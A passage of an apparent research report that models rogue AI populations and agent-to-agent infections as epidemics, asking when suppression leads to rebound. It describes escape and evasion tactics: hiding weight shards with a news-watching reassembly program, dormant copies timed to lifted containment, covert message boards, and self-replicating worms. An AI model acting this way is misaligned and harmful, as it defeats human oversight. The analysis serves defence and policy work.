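Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that a recovered agent can be affected again. If so, agents would have no immunity to lose during suppression. The assumption is reasonable for an agent whose operator deletes its memory, since the underlying model hasn't changed.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) offers similar evidence from a harmless experiment. It simulated a building evacuation and tracked how alarm spread among AI agents, who then waited in a safe area. Alarm settled at a steady level, as in an SIS model, instead of disappearing.

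The fitted transmission and recovery rates were unreliable when the researchers estimated them separately for each run, but their ratio, R0, was more stable. The steady level of an SIS infection depends only on R0, so researchers have to observe the infection growing to measure how fast it would return after suppression.

Operators could still make agents immune by adding protection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a filter that checks what assistants store in memory. The filter flagged all 104 infected samples from the main attack. An improved version wrongly flagged 4 of 24 samples that contained legitimate instructions. The tests used stored samples, so the filter's effect on a growing outbreak is unknown.

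OpenClaw also has a security setting that isolates agents from the rest of the machine, and it blocked AgentWorm completely. None of the public installations that Zhang and colleagues examined used the controls that would have stopped the worm. Operators who turn on such protection only after an outbreak would be acting like the owners who patched their machines only after Code Red returned.

### The missing experiment

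None of these studies suppressed a spreading threat and then lifted the control. No published experiment with AI agents seems to have done this, although one could easily go unnoticed in such a new field.

The closest experiment to a test of rebound comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which an automated process keeps shutting down an agent's services to free up resources. They designed it to see whether the agent would start an independent copy elsewhere to keep its service running. The threat of shutdown is continuous, so the test has no later period of weaker control.

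In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, limited resources reduced self-copying in some models, but a threat of shutdown could bring it back even when the agents had been told not to copy themselves. Suppression might therefore change how an AI threat behaves as well as how many hosts it can use, which has no close parallel in measles or malaria. Liu and colleagues studied agents within a single computing cluster, so it is unclear whether such a change would affect spread between organisations.

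A test for rebound could use a harmless instruction, such as a false note that the user prefers a certain drink. It would need many separate simulated networks, each with hundreds of agents. New agents would join unprotected, old ones would leave, and some operators would add a filter after discovering an infection. The test needs this turnover and filtering because together they create a pool of susceptible agents that infection keeps small.

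Once infection had settled at a steady level, the researchers would randomly assign some networks to continue without suppression. In the rest, they would hold infection near zero for a short, medium or long time, either by resetting infected agents (non-immunising control) or by giving agents filters (immunising control). They would then stop the control and watch for several times as long as it had lasted, because the large outbreak that followed the one-year programme described earlier did not come until six months after the programme ended.

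Each network should receive the same number of infected files when control stops. Otherwise, a long control programme might appear to prevent a rebound only because no infected files were left. The researchers would also have to repeat the introductions, because most fail by chance when R is only slightly above 1.

The main measurement would be R just after release. If R rises with the length of suppression, the susceptible pool has grown. If R stays the same, the networks behave like the AgentWorm model. Comparing total infections since suppression began with those in the networks without suppression would show whether a divorce effect occurred.

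In such an experiment, researchers could measure the susceptible pool directly without changing it, which is not possible in studies of people, such as those on malaria. They could duplicate an agent at any time, expose the duplicate to the instruction away from the network, and see whether it becomes infected.

A version with self-copying AI would need more time and much stricter containment. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test environment, but their worm took five days to reach half of 33 machines, so letting it spread, suppressing it and then relaxing control could take months. In a network that small, a suppressed worm could also easily die out by chance, which would make the results unreliable.

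The results of either version would still depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated operators to respond. If infections make operators add protection, suppressing infections will enlarge the susceptible pool almost by design. The experiment could show how large a rebound follows from a given response, but researchers would have to estimate the strength of that response from data on real organisations, such as the patching records after Code Red.

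## Models of when a rogue AI population grows or dies out

Experiments measure how often AI systems successfully copy themselves under test conditions, but a population grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka combine gains and losses in one equation, which they call a toy theory. It shows what researchers would need to measure, but it can't predict the size of a real population.

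### Growth without collaboration

In the simplest version, every AI system works alone. Time passes in rounds, each as long as a typical attempt to add members. In each round, every member makes one attempt, which succeeds with probability q and adds κ members on average if it does. A fraction μ of the existing members drop out in the same round. If N is the number of members and τ the length of a round, then

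τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if the success rate q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. If each success adds one member and a fifth of members drop out per round, the break-even success rate is 0.20.

A member stays for 1/μ rounds on average, so the effective reproduction number is R = κq/μ. With a success rate of 0.10, a member that lasts five rounds adds half a member on average before it drops out, so the population dies out. Whether the population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size, because N multiplies the whole expression for growth.

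*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives a similar threshold for AI agents that employees use without their company's approval. Some of the programs these agents create are themselves agents and create more. If a fraction φ of the programs create more at a monthly rate σ, the total grows without limit unless the share the company retires each month, δ, is larger than σφ.

Employees' agents also keep adding programs, so the total doesn't fall to zero even below the threshold. It settles at the number they add each month divided by δ − σφ. For illustration, if each employee's agent adds 0.5 programs a month and δ − σφ is 0.10, the total settles at five programs per employee. If clean-up weakens and δ − σφ drops to 0.05, it settles at ten. Near the threshold, a small cut in clean-up can therefore increase the total substantially.

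### Critical population size

AI systems can also divide work and share what they discover. In Crawley and Tanaka's second version, the whole population makes one joint attempt per round. A success adds κ members for each existing one, as might happen if the group broke into a system where every member could start new copies. The equation is the same, except that the success rate p(N) now depends on population size.

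To work out how, they treat an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. Each extra step multiplies the number of sequences to try, while it solves a constant share of the cases that were still failing. A larger group can search further, but with diminishing returns. This leads to

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate in a test with N_ref members, and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra members help. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which happens at the critical population size

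N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. Doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. To break even, that chance has to fall from 0.90 to 0.80, which takes nearly five doublings. The critical size is 16 × 1.125^(1/0.035), or about 463. A population below that size shrinks and one above it grows, even though the agents in both are equally capable.

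Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If such benefits are large enough, a species can die out below a certain number and thrive above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

In an epidemic, R falls as the infection spreads. In this model, R rises as the population grows.

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would therefore find that they couldn't sustain a population, but would be wrong to conclude the same about a thousand. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. They recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and re-estimate the critical size for each new model. They don't claim that any existing group of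 agents is close to the critical size.

### Relaxing suppression

The paper's equations can illustrate what happens when control weakens, although the paper doesn't model this itself. Suppose the teams that find and shut down rogue AI lose funding, and the loss rate halves. The break-even success rate would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Since 16 agents already succeed 10% of the time, the critical size would fall from 463 to 16.

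| Population | Success rate | R before | R after losses halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 463 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 1.41 | 2.82 |

A population of 100 that was shrinking now grows. If a success adds one member for each existing one, it goes from losing about 4% per round to gaining about 6%. The agents are no more capable than before, and the number of computers they could take over has not increased.

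In this illustration, longer suppression makes a return less likely. At the old loss rate, the population of 100 falls to about 60 after ten rounds and to 16 after about 27. The population recovers if control weakens after ten rounds, but if control weakens after 30, the population is already below its new critical size and continues to shrink. In the SIR model, longer suppression makes a return more likely because it raises R.

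These are averages, and a real population could do much better or worse. Because all members share one attempt, luck doesn't average out, even in a large population. After losses halve, the population of 100 still has about an 8% chance of falling below 16 before its first success.

The model also assumes that the rogue AI population never runs short of computers, stolen passwords or other AI systems to recruit. No supply of these can therefore build up during suppression, and a success adds as many members after ten years of control as after one day. The model explains why there might be a threshold between growing and dying out, but it can't by itself produce the build-up that causes a rebound.

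The model can't produce peak overshoot either. Its growth rate depends only on the current number of members, so a population that levels off stops at the size where gains equal losses, as an SIS infection does. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that κ could vary with population size if resources became scarce. This could make growth level off, but overshoot would need something else that changes over time, such as a stock of vulnerable computers.

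In one of their variants, the population does level off. If large groups interfere with each other, populations in the example grow only when they have between 761 and 2,610 members, so a growing population settles at 2,610. If losses then halve, the same equations give a new level of about 9,600. The increase comes entirely from weaker control and would be the same whether the earlier control had lasted a month or a decade.

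### How uncertain the critical size is

The figure of 463 depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. As a rough check, Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results for 1, 4 and 16 OpenAI agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The fits gave β between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With everything else in the example unchanged, the critical size would be about 1,800 if β were 0.025 and 88 if it were 0.069.

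Each fit uses only three data points, and many other curves would pass through them. Writing a working exploit is also only one part of adding a member to the population. The new system must then run and help with later attempts.

The critical size also depends on how agents work together. If they partly duplicate each other's work, the critical size in the example rises to about 1,714. If a shared communication channel limits how much useful work the group can do, the critical size is about 550, but no population can grow, however large, if β is below about 0.026. Some of the fitted values of β are close to that limit.

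Losses may not stay constant either. A larger population probably leaves more evidence, so defenders would find a larger share of it. Members that use the same cloud provider might all disappear on the same day. Wu and colleagues warn that shared causes of failure can shift the threshold in their model of how unsafe behaviour spreads among agents.

If μ is larger than κ, the population shrinks even when every attempt succeeds. Defenders could therefore stop growth without making attacks harder, by removing members quickly enough or limiting how many new ones each success can support.

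### Bought, rented and stolen computers

Rogue AI would need to acquire computers to run on. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to a large rogue AI population. Rogue AI could earn money from scams, get around identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. It could then spread its computers over many small sites that would be hard to find. But METR was unsure whether such populations would become an important threat, because so many steps would have to succeed.

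If a rogue AI rents its computing power, its survival depends partly on its income. In the 2024 essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, the test is whether an AI using a GPU that costs $1 an hour can earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help. Under the fuller condition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts.

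An agent that only breaks even can survive but can't pay for copies. If each agent costs $1 an hour and earns $1.10, ten agents together can support one more. The population also has to replace agents that defenders shut down, so it may not grow even if every agent is profitable.

There are good reasons to doubt that the profits would last. Rogue AI would compete for GPUs and customers with companies that run similar models legally, often more cheaply because of their scale. Crime might pay better, but as more agents tried the same scams, banks and victims would become more careful and each agent would earn less. The 2024 essay also predicts that the rogue population would level off, though perhaps at a level that is hard to reduce, as with an endemic virus.

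*Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that if an agent depends on one server or one account, shutting down that single instance can disable it, however much money it has. To survive a shutdown, the agent would need working copies elsewhere, and each copy adds to its costs.

*Root Cause*, a security blog, argues that an AI system able to break into other machines could use their idle capacity instead of renting or buying computers. Crawley and Tanaka see a precedent in criminals who already steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. *Root Cause* also says the threat of arrest, which deters some human criminals, is unlikely to deter an AI agent.

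But many of the machines that are easiest to steal are poorly suited to running large AI models. Air and colleagues note that a rogue frontier system would have to steal or recreate its own weights, and that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. For now, running on stolen machines looks more practical for smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

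The Rogue Replication Timeline, a detailed alternative version of the scenario *AI 2027*, already looks too early. It forecast about 100,000 rogue AI systems by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. About 70% of the 100,000 would focus on earning money. Governments would shut down the most harmful systems first but fail to eliminate the rest. In October 2026, Sourbut still described full escape as hypothetical. Hiding alone can't explain the mismatch, because in the scenario the whole world knows about the rogue systems.

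METR has since studied whether AI systems could start unauthorised deployments inside the companies that build them, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes. This route needs no outside computers because such a company already has the chips and the model weights. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) drew partly on what companies disclosed about their internal use of AI agents.

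EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* is also about AI development, but it models the share of AI work that makes later systems harder to oversee. Its central estimate is that this share settles at about 25%.

### Whether a rogue population could stay hidden

A population that is hard to find has a low loss rate, so hiding could matter as much as skill at attacking. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) suggests that early attempts to gain power may leave obvious traces, while more capable agents might work slowly, leave fewer traces and imitate legitimate activity. But working slowly reduces the number of attempts an agent can make before someone shuts it down.

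OpenAI's agents provide some evidence on both sides. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, researchers found that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites. The agents had used such sites as hidden message boards. Outsiders eventually found the traces, but only because they were looking, and nobody can count the ones they missed. Communicating through these websites is also much easier than running a large AI model on someone else's computer without the owner noticing.

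Companies might also lose track of their own agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible "shadow population" of agents that keep running after a company believes it has shut them down. If these agents spread across many organisations, no single authority could order all of them to stop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that AI systems couldn't yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. It noted that agents lost track of longer tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. That judgement is already dated, because an AI worm later ran for seven days without help in the experiments described earlier, though on a network with no defenders. Surviving for months while people search for it would be much harder, and no experiment has tested this.

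### Dormant copies and lifting containment too early

Even successful containment of rogue AI may leave some copies behind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) therefore divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Threat neutralisation then removes the AI itself. If authorities lift containment before neutralisation is complete, Gruetzemacher expects the threat to return at nearly its earlier size.

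This would be a rebound without overshoot. It resembles the return of an SIS infection, because containment that only cuts connections leaves the computers as vulnerable as before.

Gruetzemacher gives an example of how an AI system might survive containment. Beforehand, it splits its weights into pieces, hides them on many consumer devices, and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that containment is ending, the program reassembles the AI, which can then use what it learned from its first failure.

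The example is speculative. The AI would need access to many devices, and Gruetzemacher concedes that running a model across them might be far too slow. Owners would also replace or reset some devices, so pieces of the model could be lost. A simpler version, with complete copies stored on a few forgotten servers, seems more plausible.

Dormant copies would undo the one advantage of long suppression in Crawley and Tanaka's model. In the illustration, the active population falls below its new critical size of 16 after about 27 rounds. But if 100 stored copies restarted together when control weakened, the population would return to 100 and could grow. Copies that restarted one at a time and couldn't find each other would probably die out.

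Suppression could also favour copies that hide well, because defenders would remove the conspicuous ones first. The 2024 essay makes this argument and mentions a computer simulation of evolution in which organisms survived by playing dead. If AI systems varied enough for this to happen, the loss rate would gradually fall even with defenders working as hard as before.

Authorities would struggle to know when it was safe to lift containment. A dormant copy does nothing that a monitoring system could detect, so a quiet period is weak evidence that no copies remain. Gruetzemacher recommends keeping each measure in place until authorities have verified that the threat is gone, and restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" first.

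Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, proposed two tools for containing rogue AI. One is an AI system that hunts and removes it. The other, which he calls digital vermin, is a harmless program that spreads quickly and competes with rogue AI for computing resources. In the growth model, the first would raise μ and the second would lower κ. Gruetzemacher thinks both would be more useful for neutralising the threat after containment. Both are hypothetical, and he warns that a hunting AI might need to be as unconstrained as its target.

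The surest option is to keep some containment in place permanently. Authorities could restore electricity but leave networks disconnected, or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Both options would be enormously expensive, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose one unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival.

Replacing equipment wouldn't remove a model that anyone can download. People would still have copies on disks and file-sharing networks, and anyone with a copy could start the model again. In Dowdle's terms, these copies are a reservoir outside the population, which makes eradication unrealistic. Defenders could still keep a restarted model from spreading by leaving few vulnerable computers for it to take over.

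## Would vulnerable compute build up under long suppression of rogue AI?

Suppressing rogue AI would make vulnerable compute build up only if its attacks had been prompting much of the patching, monitoring and retiring of vulnerable machines. New vulnerable machines would also have to arrive faster than owners patched, monitored or retired them. For unpatched machines, the effect is probably modest, because many other attackers also give owners a reason to patch. The effect is harder to judge for computers that nobody watches closely. In both cases, better AI models may raise R more during a long suppression than any build-up of machines.

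### A stock of vulnerable machines

Let V be the number of vulnerable machines and a the number that become vulnerable each year. Let h be the yearly rate at which owners patch, start to monitor or retire them when rogue AI isn't attacking. During suppression,

dV/dt = a − hV

The pool grows while a is larger than hV, and levels off at a/h. If it starts at V₀, then after t years

V(t) = a/h − (a/h − V₀)e^(−ht)

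In an invented example, a is 1 million machines a year and h is 0.5, so a machine stays vulnerable for two years on average. R is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, V, and rogue AI can spread only when V is above 800,000, so R = V/800,000. Before suppression begins, the rogue AI population has settled at its endemic level, with 800,000 vulnerable machines and R at 1.

At that level, ordinary repairs remove 400,000 machines a year from the pool. Since a million arrive each year and the pool is steady, attacks must be prompting the other 600,000 repairs. When suppression ends the attacks, those repairs stop and the pool grows. It reaches about 1.27 million after one year, which makes R on release about 1.6. After four years it reaches 1.84 million and R is about 2.3. In the earlier disease example with R0 = 5, R would take more than 20 years to reach 2.3.

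The pool never exceeds 2 million in this example, so R never exceeds 2.5. Most of the rise happens in the first four years.

If defenders instead raise h to 1.5 when suppression begins, a machine stays vulnerable for only eight months on average. The pool shrinks and settles near 667,000, where R is 0.83, so no rebound can start. A restarted copy could still spread, but its chain would die out after about six machines on average, including the one it started on. R would settle at exactly 1 if h were 1.25.

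How far the pool grows depends on what share of repairs the attacks were causing. The table changes only that share and keeps arrivals and the starting point the same.

| Share of repairs due to attacks | Ordinary repair rate, h | R after one year | R after four years | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 1.59 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| 30% | 0.875 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 10% | 1.125 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
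| None | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With R at 1.11, a single restarted copy would have about a 10% chance of starting a large outbreak, compared with 60% when R is 2.5.

The assumption that R is proportional to V suits a worm like Code Red, which tried addresses at random and so found twice as many victims when twice as many existed. An AI system might instead use a public index to choose vulnerable machines to attack. Its rate of spread would then depend mostly on how long each attack takes. A larger pool of vulnerable machines would hardly change R at first, but it would let the rogue population grow larger before it ran out of machines.

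### An outbreak that has not happened yet

The example also assumes that rogue AI was widespread before suppression began. No rogue AI population is known to exist, so none has been keeping the number of vulnerable machines down. If defenders stop every attempt from the start, the pool of vulnerable machines is already at a/h, or 2 million in the example. R on release would be 2.5 whether control had lasted a month or ten years.

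Long suppression then leaves the danger unchanged. The first serious failure of control would resemble a new disease reaching a population with no immunity. For a true rebound, rogue AI would first have to spread widely enough, for long enough, to change how people look after their computers.

Fear of rogue AI could change defenders' habits even without an outbreak. Suppose companies and governments raise h to 1.5 as a precaution, which shrinks the pool to 667,000. After some quiet years they cut the budget, as Swaziland did with its malaria staff, and h falls back to 0.5. The pool passes the threshold of 800,000 in about two and a half months, and a year after the cut R is about 1.5. This build-up comes from complacency, so defenders could avoid it by continuing the repairs, whereas they can't suppress an infection and also maintain immunity that only infection provides.

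### Unpatched machines

It is uncertain what share of patching rogue AI would prompt. Code Red's return led to a burst of patching, but much patching today is automatic or a response to other attackers, who would remain active. The lower rows of the table therefore seem more realistic than the top one.

The figure could be higher if rogue AI relied on flaws that no one else knew about. Defenders would learn of these flaws from its attacks, so suppressing it would leave them open until someone else found them. A rogue AI that was better at finding flaws than other attackers would prompt more patching, and suppressing it would leave more flaws unpatched.

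Some machines stay unpatched regardless of how active attackers are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "patch lag" of years or even decades in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Operators may be unable to interrupt a system to update it, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other equipment may work only with an old version. Frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser has little patch lag.

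These neglected machines accumulate with or without suppression, so they make rogue AI more dangerous but don't produce a rebound. Most of them can't run a large AI model, but they could still support one. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, machines without a GPU carried a copy of the worm that queried a model running elsewhere and used the answers to attack more machines. Rogue AI could therefore extend its reach through many more machines than it could run on.

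### Poorly monitored compute

Patching doesn't stop rogue AI from using a computer it rents with stolen money or buys through a shell company, because the computer may already be fully up to date. Such a computer is vulnerable if its owner or the cloud provider doesn't notice what it is running, so this kind of compute needs its own values of a and h. Machines join this pool when people install them where nobody checks their use, and leave when someone starts checking or switches them off.

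One visible part of the pool is computers whose owners run AI models on them and accidentally let strangers in. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, describes a scan for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using AI models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting exposes it to the Internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and its partner Censys found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported in January that just over 30% were in China.

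Rogue AI could rely on far fewer machines than this. About 36% of the 175,108 appeared in the scan only once, while some 23,000 accounted for three quarters of all observations. SentinelLABS identifies a group of 5,000 with high capability and high availability, which were online 87% of the time on average. Some of the 175,108 may also be the same machine counted again under a new address, a problem that inflated counts of Code Red infections.

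The exposed machines mostly run small models. The most common size, on 26% of them, is 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), and 72% of the models in the scan used a heavily compressed format. By comparison, the smallest model that Air and colleagues saw copy itself has 27 billion parameters and ran on an A100, an expensive data-centre GPU. The larger Qwen model in their experiments, with 122 billion parameters, needed two H100s, which are newer and faster.

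An intruder doesn't always have to install a model, though, because anyone who finds an exposed machine can send work to the model already there, at the owner's expense. Nearly half of the machines also advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. If a rogue AI used these models to help with its attacks, those models might count as recruited members under Crawley and Tanaka's definition.

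Defenders would also find some of these machines hard to reach. Large cloud companies hosted about a third of them and could switch them off. Another third were on home or telecom networks, where often nobody has the authority to do that. SentinelLABS couldn't determine the network type for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. The scan covers less than a year, so it can't show how fast the number of exposed machines is growing.

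### Capable hardware outside the largest data centres

Better data exist on the growth of specialised AI chips. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the tracked total at the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips in early 2024 and 21.3 million at the end of 2025.

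These figures imply that compute outside the five companies grew from about 0.9 million to 6.2 million H100-equivalents, even though its share of the total fell. Most of it belongs to other known companies, which have good reason to keep track of such expensive equipment, so probably only part of the increase is poorly monitored. But the five companies' growing share isn't entirely reassuring, because rogue AI might rent chips from one of them under a false name.

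*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could find hidden AI chips to enforce an international agreement. It cites data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips could be traced to a company, and only 15% to a particular building. It estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Satellites can find large sites fairly reliably. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has an outdoor unit much like those on 43% of commercial buildings in the United States. One program that searched satellite images recognised every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

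A rogue AI population would need far fewer than 10,000 H100s to start. If each copy of the 27-billion-parameter model needs one chip, a container of 100 H100s could run about 100 copies. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also leave out gaming GPUs, which are even harder to track because people buy them in ordinary shops.

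In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run AI models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, since developers of small models often tune them to do well on particular tests. The compressed weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on such a card, although compression may make the model less capable.

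The pool of vulnerable computers can grow even if nobody buys a new one. When developers release a smaller model that can do what only a large one could do before, millions of machines that were too weak to host rogue AI may become able to host it. Measles has no close equivalent, because a person's susceptibility doesn't depend on the size of the virus.

### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers control much of the computing power that rogue AI could rent, and they are well placed to monitor it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) discusses proposals for them to keep records, verify what customers are doing and sometimes enforce rules. A customer could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a large job among several providers. Providers could detect this only if each can tell what kind of work its own chips are doing.

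Research on this problem has concentrated on training, the process that creates or improves a model, because governments want to know who is building powerful AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that measures a data centre's electricity use at least twice a second to detect the regular rhythm of training. It identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

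The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model while using the disguise.

Power monitoring that distinguishes training from inference (running a model) would miss rogue copies that only run, because inference is normal activity. To the meter, a hundred copies planning a break-in could look much like a hundred copies answering customers' questions. Monitoring would be more useful against a rogue population that tried to improve itself by training new models.

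Rogue inference might also show up as unexplained chip use or strange patterns of requests between a company's own systems. *Signals in the Noise* points out that only the companies can see these signs, and argues that monitoring will probably require rules or incentives that make companies disclose them. Until then, outsiders can't measure how much compute is poorly monitored, let alone whether that amount is increasing.

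Any increase in vulnerable compute during suppression may come mainly from ordinary demand. Companies buy chips because their customers want AI, and people buy gaming GPUs to play games, so the number of machines would rise with or without rogue AI. A long suppression would thus end in a world with more capable hardware, just as a city that grows during a malaria programme has more people to infect when the programme ends.

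Suppression could still matter by slowing the growth of monitoring. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response to such incidents, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company says it wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. If incidents push other companies to do the same, fewer incidents would mean less monitoring and a lower h than without suppression.

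The table compares the two kinds of vulnerable compute with a disease that gives lasting immunity.

| Part of the mechanism | Disease | Unpatched machines | Poorly monitored compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds hosts | Births | New machines and newly found flaws | New chips, and models small enough for older hardware |
| How the threat removes hosts | Infection leaves people immune | Attacks prompt owners to patch | Incidents prompt companies to monitor |
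| What else removes hosts | Vaccination, death from other causes | Automatic updates, other attackers, retirement | Provider checks, retirement |
| Effect of suppression on the pool | Large | Probably small | Unclear |
| Time for most of the effect | Decades | Months to a few years | Unclear |

### What each kind of control leaves behind

Taking down infected servers reduces the number of active rogue copies but leaves V unchanged. In the original example, four years of takedowns with h at 0.5 end with 1.84 million vulnerable machines and R at 2.3. If defenders also raise h to 1.5 during those years, R is 0.83 when the takedowns stop. Few rogue copies are active during the takedowns in either case, so both may look equally successful until the takedowns stop.

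Takedowns may also miss the places where rogue AI would be hardest to remove. Gruetzemacher describes a possible swarm of fairly unsophisticated agents spread over cloud servers and home devices. Measures such as closing data centres or cutting networks work only if authorities can reach the systems the AI depends on, so a swarm on consumer hardware might survive them.

Patching and monitoring both reduce the pool of vulnerable machines. A patched machine stays protected against the old flaw after security funding ends, but monitoring protects a machine only while it continues, like a preventive drug rather than a vaccine. Suppose the pool stands at 667,000 because providers are monitoring another 500,000 machines that would otherwise belong to it. If they stop, the pool rises to about 1.17 million and R to nearly 1.5 within a day.

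Defenders can also reduce the number of newly exposed machines. For example, fewer machines would become exposed if Ollama by default refused outside connections until the owner set a password. For high-end AI chips, Hendrycks and colleagues propose "compute security", which means knowing where the chips are, watching shipments and building location checks into them.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company makes almost all advanced processors, three make the memory, and one makes the lithography machines that chip factories need. They expect tracking to keep working even when authorities care about small numbers of chips. Finding chips that people have already hidden is much harder.

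The stock model gives a rough estimate of how long that gap would last. If authorities prevented all new arrivals but found none of the existing machines, a pool of 2 million with h at 0.5 would take almost two years to fall to 800,000. If the machines stayed in use for an average of five years instead of two, it would take about four and a half years.

### Better AI during suppression

The threshold of 800,000 machines depends on how well the AI spreads. If it spreads twice as well per vulnerable machine, the threshold halves to 400,000 and every value of R doubles. After one year of suppression with h at 0.5, R on release is about 3.2 instead of 1.6, and after four years it is about 4.6 instead of 2.3.

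The practical result changes more in the case with better repairs. With h at 1.5, the pool still settles near 667,000, but R is now 1.67, so a rebound can start. To prevent one, defenders would have to raise h above 2.5, so that a machine stays vulnerable for less than five months on average.

In the example, accumulation alone would take about 2.2 years to double R and could never raise it above 2.5. Improvement in the AI has no such limit in the model. If the AI's ability doubled every two years, then over four years of suppression, better AI would multiply R by four and accumulation by 2.3.

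Capability has been rising quickly. In tests by Air and colleagues, the Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters gained full control of its target in 36% of 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, Qwen3.6, which is the same size and ran on the same hardware, gained full control in 81% of 31 runs and produced a working copy in four. The difference in gaining control is too large to be chance, though the difference in working copies could be.

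The hardware requirement fell as well. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model copied itself more often on one GPU than the older 122-billion-parameter model did on two better GPUs. Better AI can therefore raise R both by succeeding more often and by being able to use more machines.

These success rates come from easy, undefended targets and can't exceed 100%, so further increases in R would have to come from faster attacks, better hiding or success against harder targets. Teams of agents could also benefit from higher success rates. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% would lower the critical population size from 463 to about 90.

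AI companies go on improving their models whether or not anyone suppresses rogue ones, but a rogue copy doesn't improve while it sits on a disk. Suppressing influenza, by contrast, may slow its antigenic drift.

New models also reach the public soon after they are built. Since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. So after five years of suppression, the AI that escapes control might be one that did not exist when suppression began. If so, defenders would be wrong to estimate its R from that of an earlier AI.

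Defenders get the new models too. If AI helps them find and fix flaws as fast as it helps attackers exploit them, rogue AI's ability to spread, per machine, might not rise at all. Neglected machines would benefit least, since better patches don't help a computer that nobody updates. The effect on a rebound depends on the gap between attack and defence. AI systems' success against undefended test machines can't show how wide that gap is.

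### Waiting for weaker control

Unlike a virus, which returns when someone happens to bring it back, an AI system might choose when to return. Waiting would help it if R keeps rising. In the example with h at 0.5, a single copy that restarts after one year has about a 37% chance of setting off a large outbreak, compared with about 57% after four years. An AI that waited until takedown teams lost their funding would also lose fewer copies once it returned, making a rebound more likely.

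Waiting also has disadvantages for a rogue AI. Owners replace the machines that hold its dormant copies, and the copies fall behind the defenders' software. Gruetzemacher also notes that AI systems which expect to be replaced soon may take large risks. A rogue AI that expected newer systems to outcompete it, or defenders to find its last copies, could decide to act early, while the pool of vulnerable compute was still small.

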